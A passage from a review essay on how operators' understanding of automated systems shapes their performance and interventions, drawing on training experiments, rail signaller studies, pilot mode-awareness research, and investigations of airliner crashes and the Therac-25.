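Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, did report better control after system training, especially with less familiar and complex faults. Operators trained on procedures did better on lower-priority tasks and were less affected by noise. These results probably come from the same operators as the 2000 paper, so they are probably not an independent replication. Both papers describe six hours of training on the same simulation and a three-hour session with noise in the middle hour. The 2000 paper analyses only the first hour of that session and the later retest, and it mentions a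 separate publication on the noise. If the operators were the same, the 2007 result may be clearer only because it uses more of the data.

The retest results are another reason to teach people how the system works. After eight months, people trained on procedures took 43% longer to identify faults, while the system-trained group had hardly slowed. But both groups kept the cabin within limits better during the hardest faults than in the first test. Sauer and colleagues think that questioning people about those faults after the first test may have prompted them to think about solutions, which would mean that the questions improved the understanding they were meant to measure.

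### Knowledge that yields an action

Kieras and Bovair help to reconcile these experiments by arguing that knowing how a device works is useful only if the user can infer from it what to do. The knowledge can be shallow, and the explanation they taught in their own experiment was science fiction. They point out that very few people know how the telephone system works, yet almost everyone can place a call. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras adds that information about a device's overall function and general principles is not important. His computer model uses the amount of inference each step requires to predict how long people pause between control actions, and response times from an experiment supported its predictions.

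On the phaser panel, operators need only a short inference to get from a dark booster light to reporting a fault. The principles taught for PLANT described relationships that unfold over time, and an operator would have had to turn them into valve settings while also keeping up production. The life-support system falls between the two. "Nitrogen cools the cabin" points directly to an action, but using it means managing several connected subsystems at once. Its training also included hours of practice predicting the effects of faults, the kind of help in using knowledge that Morris recommended.

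Similarly, a driver using cruise control learns when to brake from the rule about stationary vehicles, not from an explanation of how radar measures distance.

On this account, the benefit should appear mainly in unfamiliar situations, because someone who remembers a suitable procedure does not need to infer one. The phaser experiments and the 2007 results fit that pattern. PLANT does not, unless its principles were too hard to apply, which cannot be determined from the lack of an effect. Older studies are also divided. Sauer and colleagues cite studies in which operators given procedural instruction coped with new faults at least as well as those who had learned system principles. They also cite an experiment by Patrick and Haines in which people who had heard a "technical story" about the components handled new faults better than people trained in diagnostic rules, while the two groups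 did equally well on familiar faults. Because these experiments differ in equipment, participants and lessons, the explanation is only a plausible reading of them. A direct test would have to vary how useful the lesson is on a single system.

### Understanding, trust and leaving the automation alone

Explanations can also change how much people trust a system without making them better at predicting it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that telling people why an automated aid might err increased their reliance on it, even when that reliance was unwarranted. A likely reason is that an error seems less alarming once someone has explained it. But knowing in general why an aid errs does not help the user predict its next error. If an explanation only persuades an operator that the automation is sound overall, she will override it less often,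 both when it is wrong and when it is right. Training meant to prevent over-reliance could therefore increase it, unless it also teaches people to recognise when the aid fails.

Trust and understanding also went together in a field study of British rail signallers. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, which sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first. Signallers rarely switch the system off completely. They intervene by setting a route before it does, or by disabling it on one stretch of track. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signaller then filled in a questionnaire about the system.

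Signallers spent from 1% to 19% of their time intervening, although those observed at the same workstation had nearly identical traffic. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least said they understood the system better and trusted it more, but the two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Laboratory studies had mostly found that reliability and competence matter most for trust, but Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more in safety-critical systems, which have to be reliable anyway.

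The correlation does not establish that understanding made signallers intervene less. Perhaps those who leave the system alone seldom see their predictions fail, and so feel that they understand it. A generally favourable attitude could also produce both the high ratings and the low intervention. One of the answers gives some support to this second explanation. The signallers who intervened least were more inclined to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not indicate which route it will set. The study also relied solely on signallers' ratings of their own understanding, and such ratings are a poor guide to what people know.

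Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity. Nine of the 57 comparisons were significant, while about three would be expected by chance. The division of signallers into groups is less reliable, because one signaller, observed twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, spent very different amounts of time intervening.

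The signallers who said they understood their system intervened less, while the life-support operators who demonstrably understood theirs intervened more during the hardest faults. These findings are compatible because an operator who understands a system should intervene less when it is running normally, as the railway mostly was, and more when a fault requires action, as the cabin faults did. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of understanding unless researchers also know which ones were needed, and Balfe and colleagues did not record that.

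## How well do airline pilots understand their automation?

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods at Ohio State University used simulator problems to study how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, a core part of modern cockpit automation. In a simulator, researchers can set a problem with a known right answer and check whether the operator intervenes correctly.

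### How modes change without a command

The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb, and the autothrottle adjusts engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that can supply both with targets for a whole flight.

A pilot can instruct the automation in two ways. He can dial a single target, such as a heading of 270 degrees, into the mode control panel and press the button for a mode that achieves it. Or he can type the route into a keyboard unit, with altitudes and speeds for points along the way. He then selects lateral and vertical navigation, two modes that fly from one target to the next without further instructions. The Boeing 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied offered at least five ways to change altitude.

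Modes also change without a command from the pilot. Some changes happen when the aircraft nears or reaches a target, as when the autopilot captures an altitude. Others protect the aircraft. For example, if a pilot uses vertical speed mode to climb too steeply, the aircraft loses airspeed, and the autopilot switches to level change mode to keep the speed safe. The rate of climb may then change sharply. The only notice of the switch may be a new mode name on the display.

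Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model has a gap, and the display gives weak feedback. The switch to level change always meets the first condition, so whether it surprises the pilot depends on the other two.

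### A survey and a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 (15%) who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few replied, these percentages may not hold for all the airline's 737-300 pilots, but the respondents also described incidents in detail.

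The largest group of incidents concerned vertical navigation. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level. By the time the crew worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the descent path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. A pilot who knew that the descent depended on the stored cruise altitude could have corrected the entry long before.

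Sarter and Woods built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems pilots had reported. Twenty pilots flew it, each with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their conversion training. An observer noted what the pilots did and questioned them in quiet moments.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. As the 737 gathers speed, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward. Below 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, although three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. One of the four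 who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

Some pilots pointed out afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt the pilots would have done this in a real takeoff, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

In approach mode, the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. The pilots also had to say how they would leave this mode if air traffic control ordered them to turn away. The aircraft allowed three ways of doing this. Seven pilots knew none of them, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Six thought they could leave the mode by pressing the approach button again. If air traffic control ordered the turn because of another aircraft, the pilots might not have time to try a method that fails.

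These results do not measure pilots' overall understanding of the system, because Sarter and Woods chose troublesome situations. The pilots also described the aborted takeoff rather than performing it. But the results contrast strikingly with the pilots' routine work, and some pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots overestimate their understanding, because the simulator exposed more problems than the survey ratings had suggested. To confirm this, they would have needed to compare each pilot's rating with his own performance.

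Three pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not apply this knowledge to the aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. It resembles the result of the PLANT experiment, in which people learned the principles but controlled the plant no better.

### Why experience leaves gaps

The experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three tasks in the simulator. One was to predict what happens when a pilot climbs too steeply in vertical speed mode. All six trainees got this wrong, as did five of the 14 experienced pilots.

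Mauro and colleagues found no relation between how well pilots explained automation surprises and their flying experience, hours in automated aircraft or source of training. What mattered was the kind of surprise. In one case an aircraft overshoots the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, and 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations. In another, it misses the required altitudes during a descent in vertical navigation, and only 21% did. (The range of 19% to 86% in the paper's abstract seems to repeat numbers of pilots from the results table instead of percentages.)

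Pilots flying by hand will also overshoot the beam if they approach it too fast and at too sharp an angle. But the flight management computer works from stored data and calculations that pilots cannot see. If a pilot enters a new runway during the approach, this may leave a gap in the flight plan, and the aircraft may then continue on its last heading. There is no gap if the pilot enters the runway before a point that both approaches share. To a pilot who does not know this, runway changes seem to work on some days and fail on others.

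Airlines have left pilots to learn much of their automation through experience. In the 1990s David Learmount reported for Flightglobal on a study by a human factors team, whose co-chair said most pilots learned to handle automation mainly on the job and took about a year to become competent. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set number of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest in service. But pilots in service can keep to a few familiar methods. Sarter and Woods think this helps keep gaps in their understanding hidden, as do the rarity of situations that would expose the gaps and displays that make it hard to learn from a surprise.

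A 2013 flight-deck automation review sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, examined the errors pilots make with these systems and concluded that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training" (quoted in De Boer and Dekker, 2017, *Models of Automation Surprise*). The reviewers thought that training could improve, but that such complex systems also needed other remedies. According to *Automation Surprise*, a secondhand summary on the aviation website Avi-Go, the review found surprise to be a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the safety incidents it examined. Those figures do not measure how often surprise was the decisive factor, or how often pilots recovered from a surprise without an incident.

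### Looking at a display without taking it in

According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover that they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's movements rather than its displays. For example, they may realise they were in the wrong mode only when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. That can leave little time to recover, and in some accidents crews realised too late.

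On the simulated flight to San Francisco, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The beam's indications vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. The researchers did not time this precisely. They suggest that a disappearing symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to examine such lapses more closely. The lapses may occur because pilots scan their instruments badly, or because they do not know what the automation is about to do and so do not know when to look. De Boer and Dekker cite the study among several that identified "looking but not seeing" as a precursor of surprise. Pilots may look at a mode name without registering it because their minds are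 elsewhere, or because they do not know what it implies for the aircraft's path. Eye-movement data alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

Sarter and Woods still observed mode errors and surprises when they ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, a newer aircraft and one of the most automated airliners of its time. They also saw more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. They suspect this was because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997) covers operational experience with the same aircraft and treats surprises as symptoms of a mismatch between what people and machines can do.

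### Three surprises a year

Simulator studies cannot show how often automation surprises occur on ordinary flights. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year, or roughly one per hundred flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and one case led to damage. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Avi-Go cites a survey by Joris Field with a similar result. The 145 pilots in that survey averaged two mode confusion events a year, and vertical navigation was the greatest source.

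Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. Yet more experienced pilots did not give Mauro and colleagues better explanations. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that experienced pilots learn which functions cause trouble and avoid them, so they have fewer surprises without understanding the rules any better.

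Automation can also surprise pilots who understand it. One Dutch pilot said that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins. He knew exactly why it did this, but it still surprised him for a moment.

### Too much trust or too little knowledge?

Robert de Boer and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey had proposed one based on individual attention. On this view, pilots trust the automation more and check it less while it works well, until they miss something important. The remedy would be to make pilots more resistant to complacency.

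Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed a sensemaking model in which pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation and are surprised when what they see no longer fits it. They then have to revise that understanding, using whatever they know about the automation. The model gives a reason to prepare pilots for ambiguous and conflicting information.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each model and compared them with the answers of up to 180 pilots who had described a surprise. The last row gives percentages of those 180 events, and pilots could name several causes.

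| Question | Individual attention | Sensemaking | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a surprise reduce trust? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | No change: 59%. A fall in the upper half of the scale: 9% |
| Who notices the problem? | Often an alerting system or a colleague | The pilot himself, at any time | The pilot himself: 89%. An alert: 7%. The other pilot: 5% |
| What causes surprises? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | System malfunction: 63%. Wrong input: 24%. Too much trust: 21%. Lack of knowledge: 19%. Poor awareness: 14% |

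De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit the sensemaking model on all three points. The answers about trust favour that model, but not decisively, because Parasuraman and Manzey claim only that a single failure *may* reduce trust considerably, and the pilots answered from memory, possibly after their trust had recovered.

The survey provides limited evidence about who noticed the problem, because it asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" That wording favours surprises that pilots noticed themselves, and they cannot report those they never noticed. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem themselves.

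The pilots' answers about causes give the sensemaking model the least support. De Boer and Dekker report too much trust at 12% and lack of knowledge at 19%, but the first is a share of all 315 reasons given and the second a share of the 180 events. Counted the same way, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. The conclusion therefore depends on the 63% who blamed a malfunction. Because certified aircraft systems rarely fail, De Boer and Dekker infer that most of these pilots had misunderstood a system that was working as designed. The simulator studies make this plausible, but nobody investigated the events to confirm it. When asked about surprises in general, pilots did rate lack of knowledge a slightly more frequent cause than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

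The survey's significance tests show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, so they cannot be used to decide between the two explanations. Both could also apply to the same flight. A pilot who trusts the automation looks at it less often, and if his mental model has a gap, he may not understand what he sees when he does look.

### What pilots do after a surprise

A surprised pilot can wait to see what happens, reprogram the computer through its keyboard, select a simpler mode on the control panel, or disconnect the automation and fly by hand. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tend to switch from the keyboard to the panel when a situation becomes complicated or time runs short. Panel modes need fewer entries and less time looking down, and they mostly respond only to direct commands. One crew in the survey, told to turn away during the final descent, tried two panel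 modes, but neither would engage, so they switched everything off. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing for pilots to learn is when to turn the automation off.

Experience seems to affect whether pilots choose the keyboard or the panel. When they had to join a course soon after takeoff, 93% of the experienced pilots used the panel, while 83% of the trainees used the keyboard, which takes more work. When they had more time, during an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots used the keyboard to reprogram the computer and 83% of the trainees used the panel. Sarter and Woods conclude that experienced pilots match the level of automation to the situation, whereas trainees tend to use the highest level in any situation. Their data do not support the claim about trainees, because most trainees chose the panel, the lower level, in two of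 the three tasks compared. There were also only six trainees, so one pilot's choice changes the trainee percentage by 17 points.

Pilots made those choices in response to instructions from air traffic control, not to surprises. None of these studies measured what each pilot knew and then recorded how he reacted when the automation surprised him, so they don't show whether better-informed pilots are more likely to wait, reprogram or disconnect. But knowledge can affect whether the response works. Five of the 20 pilots in the simulator thought they could leave approach mode by switching off just the autopilot or just the flight directors, which display steering guidance. The aircraft stays in approach mode unless both are off, so a pilot who rightly decides to disconnect can still fail to leave the mode if he switches off only one.

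## What do air accidents show about crews who did not know the automation's rules?

Accident investigators have the airline's training material, the aircraft's manuals and cockpit recordings, so they can compare what pilots had been taught with what they did when the automation surprised them. In three cases between 2009 and 2019, covering four crashes, the automation followed a rule that the pilots' manuals left out or explained badly.

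### Turkish Airlines 1951: which altimeter controls the thrust?

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed into a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including the three pilots. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737 and was instructing a new first officer, who was flying. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they overlooked.

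The 737 has two radio altimeters, which use reflected radio waves to measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle uses the left one and changes to the right only if the system recognises a fault in the left. Below 27 feet, with the flaps out for landing, the autothrottle enters retard flare mode, in which it pulls the thrust levers back to idle for touchdown and stops maintaining airspeed.

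On this flight the left-hand altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, and the system accepted the reading as valid. So when the crew began their descent from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle set the thrust for touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working, so it kept following the radio beam down towards the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the beam.

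For the Dutch investigation, Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, went through the 737's manuals and training courses to find out what the pilots could have known. According to the operations manual, each of the two flight control computers received height from its own independent altimeter. A computer-based course added that the autothrottle moved the thrust levers on commands from the flight control computer, and its example showed the left computer in charge. This crew had put the right computer in charge, so they could reasonably have concluded that the autothrottle was relying on the right altimeter too. Dekker found nothing in the pilots' material to correct them. He writes that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, which differs slightly from the Board's account, but the pilots had access to neither version.

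Dekker also looked at the exam questions of another 737 training organisation. One asked what happens when the first officer's radio altimeter is out of order. The correct answer was that pilots should not use the right autopilot for the approach. One wrong answer was that the autothrottle would no longer reduce thrust for landing. A student who understood why that was wrong would have known half the rule, but the organisation gave students the questions and correct answers in advance.

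None of the pilots survived, so the crew's beliefs can only be inferred. They did know that something was wrong with an altimeter. Nearly nine minutes before the stall warning, the captain said "Radio altimeter" after a landing-gear horn had sounded far from the airport. Dekker suggests that the crew may have chosen the right-hand systems to shield the automation from the fault. This is doubtful, because about six minutes after the captain's remark they tried to engage the left autopilot as well, as the airline normally did. It did not engage, and they continued on the right one alone. When the third pilot then announced a radio altimeter failure, the captain replied only "Okay", so he may well have thought by then that the fault no longer mattered.

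The display gave one clue to the mode. When the crew selected vertical speed mode for the descent, the display should have read "MCP SPD", meaning that the autothrottle was holding the speed they had set, but it read "RETARD". The 737 shows the same word for retard descent, a mode that reduces thrust in an ordinary descent. Dekker thinks that a pilot on his 17th flight in a 737 was unlikely to remember which word to expect. The captain had far more experience, but the recordings contain no sign that anyone noticed the wrong word.

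The Dutch Safety Board gives approximate times for what the crew could have seen, counted from the moment the aircraft left 2,000 feet:

| Seconds | What happened | Did it fit what the crew wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "RETARD" appeared and the levers went to idle | Yes, the aircraft had to descend and slow down |
| 60 | The crew selected landing flaps and the levers stayed at idle | Yes, the aircraft still had to slow to 144 knots |
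| 75 | The speed fell below 144 knots | No |
| 85 | The nose rose higher than is usual on an approach | No |
| 90 | A box around the airspeed turned amber and flashed | No |
| 100 | The control columns shook to warn of a stall | No |

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto its final approach close to the runway and kept it at 2,000 feet, so it met the glide slope beam from above. It then had to descend and slow down at the same time, so idle thrust was correct for more than a minute. After that, the crew had to notice that the thrust had not come back up. They were reading the landing checklist at the time, and the third pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down.

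The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over control, and the autothrottle, still in retard flare mode, pulled the levers back to idle. By the Board's account, full thrust came only nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet. Dekker's timeline puts full thrust three seconds after the warning. Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had been unaware of a similar problem during an aborted takeoff.

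The missing rule was that the autothrottle depends on the left altimeter. Pilots who know this, and know that the altimeter is wrong, can switch the autothrottle off, and this crew had minutes to do so. But the same aircraft had had two comparable incidents shortly before, and in one of them the pilots disconnected both the autothrottle and the autopilot, although Dekker found no evidence that they had diagnosed the fault. They presumably reacted to what the aircraft was doing, as the crew of flight 1951 could have done if they had been watching the airspeed.

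In 2004, five years before the crash, Boeing added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure. It told them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach if a radio altimeter was out of order, but it didn't cover faults that begin in flight. That year Boeing also reviewed two flights on which retard flare had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests, it concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene in time. After the crash, Boeing told airlines in a bulletin that the autothrottle on "some 737s" uses the left altimeter whichever autopilot is on. Dekker objects that pilots cannot tell whether they are flying one of those aircraft.

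### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stops controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Earlier in the approach the aircraft had been too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation started a climb instead.

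The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot has put them and does not control airspeed. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, writes that Boeing designed HOLD so that a pilot could adjust the thrust for a moment by simply moving the levers. In older aircraft, he had to disengage the autothrottle first. HOLD is convenient, but a pilot who doesn't know the rule switches off automatic speed control without meaning to when he moves the levers.

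The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described these automated systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Asiana argued that its pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, according to GBH (2014), a US public broadcaster.

The NTSB (2014) found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The trade publication AIN's *Asiana 214* suggests that the monitoring pilot missed the mode changes because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further. If so, the crew was misled in much the same way as the one at Schiphol, because both crews wanted to lose speed at first and the wrong mode initially did what they wanted.

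The crew also came close to returning the 777's autothrottle to speed control, which happens when the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The pilot flying called for his flight director to be switched off, but NTSB slides show that the two flight directors were never off at the same moment. According to the slides, switching both off together was an informal practice, not mentioned in the 777's manuals, that pilots followed on some kinds of approach but not on visual approaches like this one. AIN, however, says that Asiana's procedures for visual approaches required it. If so, following the procedure would have protected even a crew who did not know what it did. But pilots who don't know the reason for a step may not see why it matters that both switches are off at once.

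At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, 25 seconds from the ground at that rate, and the thrust levers were still at idle. It did not meet the criteria for continuing the approach. The monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, and added full thrust, but too late to climb away.

The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported. The NTSB put less weight on understanding in its formal finding, which named four probable causes: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated the speed control, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and they delayed abandoning the approach after realising they were too low and slow. Knowing about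 the autothrottle's HOLD mode would have directly addressed the second cause. It might also have made the pilots watch their speed more closely, but it would not have corrected the descent, and pilots don't need to know anything about the autothrottle to abandon a bad approach.

### The 737 MAX: a procedure in place of an explanation

In the third case, unlike the other two, the manufacturer had deliberately relied on pilots to cope without an explanation. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019). On both flights, a false sensor reading made the MCAS software push the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

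According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing provided no training on MCAS because it expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, in which the stabiliser moves when nobody has commanded it. Pilots' existing procedure for runaway trim, cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, works whatever is causing the movement.

The assumption had some basis, because people can carry out a memorised procedure without understanding the device, as most of the rote learners did on the phaser panel. But pilots begin the runaway trim procedure only when they recognise runaway trim, and MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, which may not have looked like the continuous movement they had practised for. The pilots also had other warnings to deal with. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) reports that alarms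 on the Ethiopian flight "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit".

Three flights tested the assumption. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They knew nothing of MCAS, but they used the two switches and completed the flight. An extra pilot in the cockpit may have helped them. The crew of flight 610, which crashed the next day, never used the switches. The Ethiopian crew had more information than either of the others, because after the first crash the FAA had issued an emergency directive that referred pilots to the runaway trim procedure (FAA, 2021). They used the switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

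So the procedure could succeed without an understanding of MCAS, but it was unreliable, and the Ethiopian crew crashed even though they had been reminded of it. MCAS worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, so a crew who knew this could also have stopped it by extending the flaps, if they were flying slowly enough. They would still have had to work out, while alarms were going off, that MCAS was causing the problem.

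In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB was concerned that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed when it assessed the hazard, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB also found that manufacturers could make such assumptions without clear FAA guidance on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' recognition and response, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions on the two flights, so its findings show that the assumption was unsafe but do not establish that ignorance of MCAS caused either crash.

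The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detect a steep angle. The FAA also required pilots to train for MCAS faults in a simulator. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. In 2024 the FAA also revised its rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems to give more attention to failures that can stay hidden. Disclosure to the FAA makes a system like MCAS harder to overlook, but pilots will understand the system better only if their manuals and training also explain it.

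### Flights that did not crash

Investigators study these flights because they ended in accidents. If no pilot of a certain aircraft knows a rule, crews that land safely are as ignorant of it as crews that crash. This was roughly true of the 737 if Dekker is right that nothing available to pilots contained the altimeter rule. It was also true of the MAX before October 2018. Ignorance of the rule therefore can't explain why the crew of flight 1951 crashed when others did not, although a crew who knew the rule might have avoided the accident.

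Wrong altimeter readings were common on flights that landed safely. The Dutch Safety Board examined data from 1,143 earlier flights by the accident aircraft and counted 148 instances of false radio height. Boeing had received only 12 reports between 1999 and 2008 of a false height triggering retard flare on this family of 737s. The true number of such events is probably higher, because pilots reported only some of the altimeter faults that appeared in flight data. Even so, it seems that a false reading usually did no harm and led to a crash only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

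Pilots also commonly overlook mode changes. Dekker and two colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements on 12 flights and found that in about two-fifths of the 512 mode changes, crews never looked at the display. Investigators know which indication turned out to matter, so "RETARD" is bound to seem more conspicuous in hindsight than it was in the cockpit. In an earlier study that Dekker cites, pilots did not look at the display during 62% of the automatic mode changes they had not expected, compared with 45% of those they had. This suggests that understanding the automation helps pilots look at the right time, since they have to know the rules to expect a change. But the benefit is modest, because pilots still did not look during almost half of the changes they expected.

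*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) gives some idea of how often ignorance of the automation's rules is to blame for accidents. It summarises 37 events for the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute. About 20 involved aircraft, and the rest ranged from a ship's grounding to a morphine overdose from an infusion pump. Each event's heading gives a brief reason, but only three headings plainly name the operator's ignorance or misunderstanding of the automation. Two of these events were the crashes of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya and an A320 at Bangalore. In the third, a US soldier in Afghanistan accidentally called an air strike on his own position because he did not know how a device reset itself.

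In several other events, operators were wrong about the automation's current state. In 1983, the crew of Korean Airlines flight 007 left the autopilot in heading mode. The navigation system was set to take over, but could do so only if the aircraft was within 7.5 miles of the planned route and pointing sufficiently towards it. These conditions were apparently never met, and the early 747 seems to have had no indicator showing that heading mode was still active. The aircraft drifted into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. A pilot who knew when the navigation system could take over would have had a reason to check whether it had, but would still have needed a display that showed this.

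In another case, an A300 off the Florida coast slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed its pilots had set, and stalled. The pilots apparently believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, but it had disengaged. The only signs were a mode label that had turned from green to amber and a button light that had gone out. An alarm would have helped this crew more than further instruction in the rules, since they may already have known what happens when an autothrottle disengages.

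Three events out of 37 do not give a reliable rate, because Sheridan and Nadler chose their cases for the lessons they offered, and several had nothing to do with automation. A heading of a few words also cannot cover every cause of an event. Sheridan and Nadler blame poor design for almost all the events, and a design that is hard to understand may cause an operator's ignorance.

A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied a more uniform group of events, 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997 worldwide. It judged that crews' inadequate interaction with automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of them, or about 15. This category presumably includes pilots who knew the rules but pressed the wrong button or failed to look at the display, so the share involving ignorance of the rules was probably smaller.

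## How does understanding affect the way clinicians use and override medical devices?

Medical devices have also killed people after their makers left necessary information out of the operator's manual. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987.

### The Therac-25: an overdose that looked like an underdose

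The Therac-25 treated patients with either X-rays or electrons. The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal. When the software detected a fault, it stopped the treatment in one of two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", meant for less serious faults, the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing P, up to five times. The screen often gave the reason only as "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to *The Operator Interface*, the operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them.

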